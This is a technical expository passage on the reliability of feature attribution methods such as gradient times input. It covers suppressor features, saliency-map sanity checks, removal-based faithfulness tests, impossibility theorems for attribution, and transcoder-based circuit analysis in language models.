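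Whitening the data before training can also remove the correlations. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried five whitening transformations with 16 attribution methods in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. With the best three, the scores were on average nearly as good as on backgrounds without correlations, although the benefit varied between methods.

Their mathematical analysis of two features gave almost the opposite ranking. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others cannot predict, removed the suppressor completely, but it was one of the two weakest transformations on the images. Clark and colleagues explain that its success does not extend to more than two features. They conclude that whitening often helps but offers no fundamental protection.

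### Is the score wrong?

All these tests count an explanation as correct if it highlights features related to the outcome. One can reply that gradient times input isn't meant to identify such features. The model computes x₁ − x₂, so at (4, 3) the second term is −3. If someone recorded 0 instead of 3 for x₂, the output would rise from 1 to 4, as the score implies. A hospital deciding whether to stop recording patients' ages would want to know that its model uses them, even if age were unrelated to the outcome.

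*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice between two aims and argues that the right choice depends on the application. In its credit risk example, the explanation should be true to the model, because an applicant wants to know what would change the decision. In biological research, the explanation should be true to the data, because the scientist wants to learn about genes rather than a particular model.

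Scores that are true to the model can involve combinations of features that never occur in practice, a drawback that *ExplainerPFN* (2026) also notes. In the sensor example, changing the heartbeat cannot change x₂ alone. If the noise rises from 3 to 4, the inputs become (5, 4) and the output is still 1. The score of −3 correctly describes an edit to the recorded number, but it wrongly suggests that a stronger heartbeat would lower the output.

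Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but argue that this is rarely enough for people's purposes. For example, a hiring model may give a nonzero weight to an applicant's sex either to predict performance from sex or to correct another feature, such as a test score, for a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with performance. An auditor would want to treat these cases differently, but the score could be the same in both.

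The two-sensor model shows why a better formula for the scores cannot fix this. In a second dataset where x₁ and x₂ are independent and the outcome is x₁ − x₂, the best model is the same, and its scores at (4, 3) are again (4, −3). But x₂ is now informative by itself, because the outcome tends to fall as x₂ rises. Since the model and the example are identical in both cases, no method that uses only them can distinguish a suppressor from an informative feature.

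## Do the scores show what the model learned or only what the input looks like?

People usually view importance scores for an image classifier as a map, with each pixel shaded by its score. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so the map can resemble the picture and look like a sensible explanation whatever the model does.

Take a row of four pixels that crosses from a dark area into a bright one, and two networks with different slopes:

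| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slopes of network A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores for A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Slopes of network B | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Scores for B | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.8 |

In both networks, the size of the score jumps between the second and third pixels, where the picture has an edge, but neither network's slopes change there.

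Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warned about this effect in *SmoothGrad*. They found that multiplying by the pixel values tends to give simpler and sharper maps, but that some of the sharpness may come from the original image, so they showed their maps with and without the multiplication. Ancona and colleagues shared this doubt, although they defended the product as a measure of a feature's contribution. They also warned that people prefer explanations that match their own expectations, which disadvantages methods that describe the network more accurately.

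### What random weights would give

To see how much of the input image would still show in the scores if the weights carried no information, suppose that each pixel has a value x and a weight w, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The score is wx, and its size is |w||x|.

For a standard normal value, the average square is 1 and the average size is m = √(2/π), or about 0.80. It follows that

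variance of |x| = 1 − m²

variance of |w||x| = 1 − m⁴

covariance of |w||x| and |x| = m − m³ = m(1 − m²)

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances, and using 1 − m⁴ = (1 − m²)(1 + m²), gives

correlation = m / √(1 + m²) ≈ 0.62

So the size of a score correlates at 0.62 with the pixel's brightness, measured from zero, even though the model is pure noise.

Now take a second random model with weights v and apply it to the same picture. The covariance of |w||x| and |v||x| is m² − m⁴, and both have a variance of 1 − m⁴, so

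correlation = m² / (1 + m²) ≈ 0.39

The two models are unrelated, so the correlation between their scores comes entirely from the picture. The correlation disappears if the scores keep their signs, because w and v are each as likely to be negative as positive, which makes the average of wx · vx zero.

The same calculation applies to localised Connection Weights, which also multiplies the input by one number per feature. The slopes of deep image classifiers can look random, even though a trained network's slopes are not. When Smilkov and colleagues made changes to a photograph that were too small for a person to notice, the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, although the network still classified every version correctly.

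*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a similar experiment that multiplied each of its real photographs by two different sets of random numbers and compared the results. The photograph dominated the product, which suggests that gradient times input could mostly reproduce the input when the gradients are noisy.

### Randomising a trained network

The main experiments in that paper, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, used trained networks. They argued that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. They started at the output of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomised one block of layers after another in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. They also tested smaller networks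 trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

They compared the maps before and after with four measures. The first two are Spearman's rank correlation with and without the scores' signs, which compares the order of the pixels' scores. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps by brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

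Adebayo and colleagues counted the plain gradient as passing because it changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed because it barely changed.

Gradient times input gave a mixed result. In its maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks had random weights. The maps were also clearly similar to the original map by SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute scores. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, as it did for the plain gradient. As in the random case above, the input image is visible in the sizes of the scores but not in their signs.

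Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The signs of the gradient times input scores changed, yet the digits remained clearly visible in the maps. An analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, although the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

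### Signs and black pixels

Some of the similarity comes from how one measures it. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, compared absolute scores and found rank correlations of nearly 1 for integrated gradients on handwritten digits. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, tracing the high correlations to two choices.

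The first was to include the black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero in every network. If 80% of the scores tie at zero and the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation is still about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, and it stayed there. They found nearly the same correlation, 0.42, when they multiplied a picture by random vectors and compared the products. This is close to the calculated 0.39, although the 0.42 is a rank correlation and the pixels of a digit do not follow a normal distribution.

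The second choice was to ignore the signs of the scores. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly add that they have not shown that attribution methods are trustworthy, only that this experiment did not show them to be untrustworthy.

Their reply matters less to someone who looks at a map of absolute scores, because taking absolute values removes the signs, which are what changed. Smilkov and colleagues did find that absolute slopes gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have slopes of opposite sign. But when a gradient times input map shows absolute scores, its most visible feature is also the one that random weights reproduce.

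### Separating the product from the slope

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication. They computed integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without the factor (x − x′), while randomising the network from the top. From the third layer onwards, only the maps without the factor looked random. SSIM was almost half as high without the factor, but the rank correlation was close to zero in both cases, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

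The result was different for text. Randomising the weights of BERT, a language model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, produced scores that no longer resembled the originals, with or without the multiplication. One reason is that a word's embedding has no visible pattern comparable to the outline of a bird. Another is that each word's score was the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative scores could cancel. The problem of seeing the input in the explanation therefore mostly affects images, at least when scores are added up in this way.

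### Can a good explanation stay the same?

The randomisation test assumes that the right explanation for a trained network differs from the right one for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that this may be false for common datasets. In images of digits, for example, the digit is the only object, so even an untrained network responds mainly to it. Similar maps for the trained and random networks could then both be right.

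They designed tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random network had to differ. In one task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect the deletion. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's maps highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

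Yona and Greenfeld did not test gradient times input, so their experiments don't show that its scores reflect what the model learned. On their tasks, the multiplication might keep the irrelevant photograph visible even if the slopes for its pixels were mostly close to zero. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that a failed check applies to one combination of method, network and task, and does not prove that the method's scores are unrelated to the weights in every case.

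Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the test. First, noise does very well on it. A map of random numbers is unrelated to the original network's map, so its SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of why the plain gradient passes. Second, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse on randomisation than the gradient and gradient times input, but better at predicting the effect of blurring parts of the image.

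Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, and the pixel should score zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from two equally large groups, and every activation in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group has at most a 6% chance of contributing more. The bright areas of the map can therefore stay in place for reasons unrelated to multiplying by the pixels.

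Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has them, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. An accurate explanation should then stay similar too. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank methods by how much the map changes.

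### Newer versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revisions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over several samples to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the layers or the choice of a similarity measure. Under both revisions, gradient times input still multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the image remains part of the scores.

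Researchers still use the original test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG16 to check a new family of explanations. It acknowledges the test's known shortcomings and treats it as one diagnostic among others, but rates the variant whose maps changed most as the best. Binder and colleagues' argument about noise applies to that ranking.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a particular task. That they are not sufficient is well supported, but the claim that they are necessary needs qualifying, because Binder and colleagues showed that an accurate explanation may have to stay partly the same after randomisation. It would be fairer to require the map to change where the network's behaviour does.

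### Controls for a map

The simplest control is a map of the input alone. For each pixel, it shows |x − x′|, the distance from the baseline, which is the pixel's brightness when the baseline is black. If a gradient times input map highlights a tumour that is also the brightest thing in a scan, the input-only map highlights it too, so the gradient times input map is poor evidence that the network has learned to recognise tumours.

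The correlation between the two maps is useful only when compared with the value that random weights would give for the same kind of image. That value is 0.62 for normally distributed pixels, and 0.78 if 80% of the pixels are zero and the rest are normally distributed.

Scores can be correct even when they correlate highly with the input. A model that adds up all the pixels has a slope of 1 for every pixel, so its gradient times input map is identical to the picture, and every score is right. But we would have to look at the slopes to know this, because the same map could be made from the picture without the model.

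The second control is to compute the same scores for several networks with the same structure but random weights in every layer. If the trained network's map resembles the random networks' maps as much as those resemble each other, the comparison gives no evidence that the map depends on training. It is best to compare both the signed scores and their absolute values, and to leave out pixels at the baseline. For localised Connection Weights, this control takes almost no extra compute, since each random network requires only one more matrix product.

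The third check is to look at the gradient before it is multiplied by the input, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend for any method that uses this multiplication. If an outline appears only after the multiplication, it probably came from the input image. The plain gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so it is useful for checking the map of scores but is not a substitute for it.

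Even the plain gradient can look like the input, because the input determines which ReLUs are on. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. This pattern is the same for every pixel in a uniform area but changes at an edge. A random filter can therefore produce a gradient map that looks like a drawing of the object's edges, so the plain gradient also has to be compared with the gradients of random networks.

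## Do the scores predict what happens when inputs are removed?

One way to check a score is to set the feature to zero, run the network again and see how much the output changes. At the input (2, 1), the two-unit network outputs 3, and gradient times input gives scores of 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. If these scores predict the effect of removal, setting x₁ to zero should lower the output by 4, and setting x₂ to zero should raise it by 1.

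| Removed | New input | h₁ | h₂ | New output | Fall in output | Gradient times input | Localised Connection Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x₂ | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The prediction for x₂ is right, but removing x₁ leaves the output unchanged at 3. Removing x₁ switches off h₁, which supplied the whole output, but it also removes the −4 that kept h₂ off, so h₂ switches on and supplies 3 instead. h₂ doesn't contribute to the gradient at (2, 1) because its gate is closed there. Following that gradient to x₁ = 0 would give an output of −1, but a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative.

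Localised Connection Weights gives x₁ the correct score of 0 only by coincidence, since it also gives x₁ a score of 0 at (1, 3), where removing x₁ raises the output from 7 to 9. At (1, 1), where every gate is on, both methods give (0, 2). Both scores are wrong, because removing x₁ raises the output by 1 and removing x₂ leaves it unchanged.

Occlusion avoids the problem by using the measured fall in output as the score, which gives (0, −1) at (2, 1). The name comes from covering part of an image with a grey patch and watching the classifier's output. Ancona and colleagues point out that the occlusion score also equals the feature's value times its average slope as that feature alone moves between zero and its actual value. As x₁ falls from 2 to 0, the slope is 2 until x₁ reaches 1.5, 0 until it reaches 0.5, and −2 after that, so the average is 0. Integrated gradients also averages slopes,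 but it moves all the features together, so here it gives the same (4, −1) as gradient times input.

Occlusion is slow because it requires a new run of the network for every feature. Some versions take hours for a single image.

### Removing groups of features

Removing features one at a time can miss what they do together. Ancona and colleagues therefore defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every group S of n features,

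sum of the scores in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is completeness with a zero baseline. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), gradient times input satisfies only Sensitivity-2. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 but not Sensitivity-2, because its scores add up to −1, while removing both features lowers the output by 3.

The five methods that Ancona and colleagues compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only in the linear case from the first section. The proof relies on interactions, where the effect of removing two features together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

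Gradient times input can be wrong even when inputs don't interact, as in x₁² + x₂². For this function, occlusion and integrated gradients match the effect of every removal exactly. At (3, 1), both give (9, 1). Gradient times input gives (18, 2) because it applies each input's slope at that point to the whole distance from zero, as if the slope were constant.

### How large are the errors in trained networks?

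Ancona and colleagues tested this on image classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on two networks that classify film reviews from IMDB. For each example, they set 100 random groups of features of a given size to zero, one group at a time, and recorded the change in the output. They computed the correlation between these changes and each group's total score. They repeated this for group sizes from one feature to about 80% of the features, and averaged the results over about 1,000 examples per dataset.

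Gradient times input did best on the simplest networks. On the shallow, nearly linear review classifier, its correlation with the measured changes was close to the maximum at almost every group size. On a small digit classifier with tanh units, it came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did. On Inception V3, a much deeper network, the scores from all the gradient-based methods often had the wrong sign, so they did not reliably show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

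Occlusion identified the few most important features best, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. In one image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output fastest at first. After about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients had a larger effect. Removing one white pixel may matter little while others in the same area remain, so the output changes only when they are removed together.

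These correlations are a lenient test, because scores that were all exactly ten times too large would still correlate perfectly. In the image tests, removing a pixel meant setting it to zero, which was mid-grey because Ancona and colleagues coded pixels from −1 to 1. Removing part of a digit's black background therefore made that part brighter.

Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with infidelity, the average squared difference between the change the scores predict and the actual change. Infidelity increases when the scores are the wrong size. They also suggest removing square patches instead of scattered pixels, because most of what a missing pixel contained can be inferred from its neighbours.

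### A theorem about complete methods

Sensitivity-n concerns features set to zero. People also use scores to ask about smaller changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large class of methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

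A model with one input shows why. Take

A(x) = x/2

B(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

A and B are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With a zero baseline, completeness forces the score at x = 2 to be 1 for both. But a small increase in x raises A and lowers B, so you can't tell from the score which way the output will move.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It applies to methods that satisfy completeness and a second rule, which Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. Under linearity, if a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy the two rules. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added.

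The theorem also needs two assumptions:

1. The question is about values of the feature within some distance of its current value. The feature can also take values outside that range, and at least part of the baseline lies there.
2. The possible models include every model that behaves in the way the user is asking about within the range and follows a simple two-piece linear function outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can do this.

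Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as rising and falling, using only the feature's score. For each behaviour, take the probability that the user recognises it in the least favourable model. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which the user could also achieve by flipping a coin.

This result covers the worst case, and the scores may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tables, plain gradients and two other methods that depend only on the network's behavior near the example sometimes did much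 better. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

### Does the theorem cover weight-times-input scores?

Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss gradient times input, and their theorem does not generally apply to it, because the method is not complete in networks with biases. For B at x = 2, the slope is −1, so the score is −2, which correctly implies that the output falls as x rises. Gradient times input is complete in ReLU networks without biases, but unlike B, these networks cannot change slope between zero and the example, so they do not meet the theorem's second assumption.

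Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient always describes sensitivity correctly for small enough changes. If a feature isn't zero, dividing its gradient times input score by its value gives the gradient, so the same guarantee applies. The guarantee does not cover larger changes. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the slope for x₁ describes the output correctly only down to x₁ = 1.5.

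Localised Connection Weights is not complete either, but it has a more basic problem. The functions

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

ReLU(x − 10) + ReLU(10 − x) = |x − 10|

have the same weights and different biases. At x = 2 the first rises and the second falls, but both get a score of 0. No theorem about completeness is needed to see that this score cannot separate them.

The theorem is less damaging for removal than it may sound, because under the first assumption, the changes it concerns do not have to reach the baseline. When x goes from 2 to 0, A and B both lose exactly 1, as their complete score implies. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the effect of removing all the inputs, but not that they predict the effect of other changes.

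### Choosing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the task precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. If each try has a probability p of revealing the change, n tries find it with probability

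1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, 22 tries are enough for a 90% chance of detecting a change. The method produces no false positives, but when features can act together, the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output, if the output cannot change too sharply.

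Yeh and colleagues keep one score per feature but fit the scores to the input changes the user cares about. They derive a formula for the scores with the lowest infidelity, and several existing methods are special cases of it. The best scores are the gradient for very small changes to one feature at a time, occlusion scores for removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values for removing groups of features with a particular weight for each group size.

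In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the choice matters a great deal:

| Aim | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Match each single removal (occlusion) | 0 | −1 |
| Average over both orders of adding the features (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |
| Minimise the squared error over all three removals | 4/3 | 1/3 |

The last pair of scores is the best compromise if removing x₁, removing x₂ and removing both matter equally, but it mispredicts each effect by 4/3. A user who cares about all three removals would do better to report the three measured effects than to reduce them to two scores.

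*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method that deliberately satisfies neither completeness nor linearity, so the theorem does not apply to it. The same is true of localised Connection Weights, so falling outside the theorem is not evidence that a method's scores are right.

### Removing words from a prompt

In a language model, the features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's gradient times input score is usually the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. Researchers test the method on open models because computing the score requires access to the model's weights.

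*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared gradient times input with other scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews or answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. In the deletion test, Huang and Chan removed the highest-scoring 5% of tokens, then the next 5%, and so on, and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. If the scores are good, the answer should flip early. In the insertion test, they added the highest-scoring tokens first, which should quickly restore the original answer if the scores are good.

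The table gives the average flip rate over all the steps of each test. Higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion.

| Scores | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
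| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

(Attention scores show how strongly the model's last layer draws on each token. Value Zeroing sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect.)

Gradient times input beat random scores in all four columns, and it did at least as well as integrated gradients, which took about ten times as long. Multiplying by the input helped a little on Llama and made almost no difference on Mistral. Attention and Value Zeroing did better than gradient times input on deletion on average, but this depended on the task. On Llama, gradient times input scored 0.296 for the yes-or-no questions, against 0.239 for attention. For the long IMDB reviews, it scored 0.193, not far above the 0.177 for random scores, and attention scored 0.257.

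Value Zeroing took 45 seconds per review on Llama, compared with 0.6 seconds for gradient times input. For someone who needs scores for thousands of prompts, the difference in speed may matter more than the difference in accuracy.

Huang and Chan also ran softer tests, which set each token's embedding to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on its score. They found that an earlier version of these tests was unfair because it kept far more words for some methods than for others. On IMDB reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 19 with gradient times input. Random scores looked better at preserving the model's output (0.132 versus 0.086), mostly because more of the review was left.

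With the expected number of words held equal, gradient times input was clearly better than random scores at choosing which tokens to keep (0.595 against 0.510 on Llama-3.1-70B). It was slightly worse than random at choosing which tokens to remove (0.372 against 0.377). On removal, integrated gradients did worse still, while attention scored 0.416. Keeping the tokens with high gradient times input scores therefore helped preserve the output, but removing them did not disturb it more than removing random tokens. One possible reason is that the rest of the prompt often contains the same evidence, much as h₂ compensated when x₁ was removed.

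Removing a token normally also changes how strongly the model attends to the others. When Huang and Chan kept the attention pattern from the original prompt, the results on the smaller models improved, and gradient times input beat random scores on average on both models, at both keeping and removing tokens. This fits the two-unit example, where the error came from a gate that switched during the removal.

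### Prompts with several sentences

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, removed whole sentences from prompts for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested integrated gradients but not gradient times input. They measured how quickly the probability of the original answer fell as they removed the highest-scoring sentences. A lower number means a faster fall, which is better. On questions that require several facts, integrated gradients scored 0.474 with Llama 3 8B, while a method that removes one sentence at a time scored 0.341. The removal method also did better in six of the other seven comparisons in their main results.

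That method had an advantage, however, because it computed its scores by replacing a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, and the test replaced sentences in the same way. The result supports choosing a method for a stated task, but it does not show that removal scores would also do best with a different replacement.

Sentences in the prompt can also affect the answer indirectly, through the reasoning that a model writes before answering. Walker and Ewetz trace influence from the prompt through each generated sentence, instead of adding up only the direct scores. This improved every base method in all their removal tests, and lowered the result for integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412 in the example above. So part of the error in a prompt's scores can come from how people combine the scores for separate answer tokens, even if each score is accurate.

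### What should replace a missing word?

A removal test must either replace the removed feature with something else or close the gap. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter with the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". An attention score selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the important words. To test this selection, one can delete the other words or replace them with words from unrelated examples.

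| | Deletion | Substitute words |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Share of the original signal that remains | 79% | 39% |
| Random selections that it beats | 92% | 68% |

The last row compares the two words with 50 random selections of the same size. Without this comparison, 39% would be hard to judge. Heavy editing of any text can greatly change a model's output, so a large change does not by itself show that the right words were removed.

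Basu and Chakraborty ran this comparison on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, using attention and gradient scores. They kept the top 20% of tokens and deleted the rest. In 18 of 56 cases, the selected tokens preserved the answer less well than random ones usually did. Fourteen of those 18 cases used gradient scores, which is half of all the gradient cases. Gradient scores were often highest for words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. But for Llama 3.1 8B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the gradient's selection beat 97% of random selections when the other tokens were deleted and 90% when they were replaced with substitute words.

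For attention scores, changing the replacement could reverse the result. On the same task, attention scores for Llama 3.2 beat 86% of random selections when inputs were deleted, but only 43% when they were replaced with substitutes. Gradient scores for that model beat about 83% either way. On long film reviews, substitutes usually gave the better result, perhaps because deleting 80% of a review leaves text very unlike a review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing with at least two replacements and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the scores.

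Replacing words with special mask tokens worked worse than either option. In a small test on GPT-2, gradient scores beat 53% of random selections when words were deleted, but only 22% when they were masked. GPT-2 was not trained on masked text, so its output after masking is weak evidence of how much the missing words mattered.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in random tokens that have been replaced by a mask. Because the mask is then a familiar input that signals missing information, the drop in the output after masking a token measures that token's effect more reliably. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

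Madsen and colleagues distinguish two requirements for removal tests that are often confused. The model must have learned to handle the removal, and the score must predict the removal's effect. Training with masks helps the model handle removals but does not guarantee that the score predicts their effects. For example, even if zeros were ordinary inputs for the two-unit network, gradient times input would still give x₁ a score of 4 at (2, 1), although removing x₁ would not change the output.

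## How are weights times activations used inside language models, and which weights matter?

A token's score can show that a word in the prompt mattered, but not what the model did with it. To find out, researchers multiply the activation of a unit inside the model by the weight that connects it to a later unit. The activation replaces the input value, and the weight replaces the coefficient.

Transformers suit this kind of analysis because their components add their outputs together. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds to the stream the output of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP, a small network with one hidden layer that processes each token separately. A later unit that takes a weighted sum of the stream therefore receives a separate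 contribution from the embedding and from each earlier component.

### Why an ordinary MLP gets in the way

The contributions are no longer simple once they pass through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write out gradient times input for a unit with activation z before an MLP and a unit with activation z′ after it:

z · ∂z′/∂z = z · (∂z′/∂y) · (∂y/∂z)

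where y is the MLP's output. The last factor depends on which of the MLP's hidden units are on, so it changes from prompt to prompt, just as the slope for x₁ in the two-unit network changes from 2 at (2, 1) to −2 at (1, 3). Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping an activation, has the same limitation.

Suppose on one prompt, a unit for Polish surnames helps activate a later unit. This does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later unit, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts gives a general answer but no longer shows how much the connection mattered on any one prompt.

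Dunefsky and colleagues get around the problem with a transcoder, a wide network trained to imitate one MLP. For an MLP input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · z + b_dec

A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, with a penalty on large activations, so only a few of its units are on for any token. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers, and its transcoders have 32 times as many units. Researchers call these units features, although they are not inputs to the model.

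Transcoder features are usually easier to interpret than the MLP's own hidden units, which often respond to many unrelated things. Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 random features from one transcoder, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a similar network that reconstructs activations instead of imitating the MLP.

### A fixed weight between two features

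Each transcoder feature has an encoder, the weights it uses to read the residual stream, and a decoder, the list of numbers it adds to the stream for each unit of activation. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j on the same token is

aᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder and eⱼ is the encoder of feature j. The part in brackets is a dot product: one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If dᵢ is (1, 2) and eⱼ is (3, −1), it is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. With an activation of 4, feature i contributes 4 to the value that feature j receives. With an activation of 0, it contributes nothing.

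The dot product is a virtual weight, and it is the same for every prompt. As in Connection Weights, it is a product of weights that leaves out activation functions. Leaving them out causes no error here because there is no activation function between the two features. The source's activation function has already been applied in aᵢ, and the target's is applied only after all the contributions are summed.

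Gates matter again when a contribution passes through several features in turn. Dunefsky and colleagues handle this by tracing back through the features active on one prompt, and they note that this equals gradient times input. They also treat the model's normalisation steps as multiplication by a constant. The calculation is done on the transcoder, so it describes the original model only as well as the transcoder imitates it.

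### De-embeddings

The same dot product can link a feature directly to words. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and call the resulting list of numbers, one per token, a de-embedding. It shows how much each token would directly contribute to the feature, and computing it doesn't require running the model on any text.

For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. The tokens are clearly surname endings, but "Polish" is a little narrow, since "-chenko" is Ukrainian and "-oglu" is Turkish.

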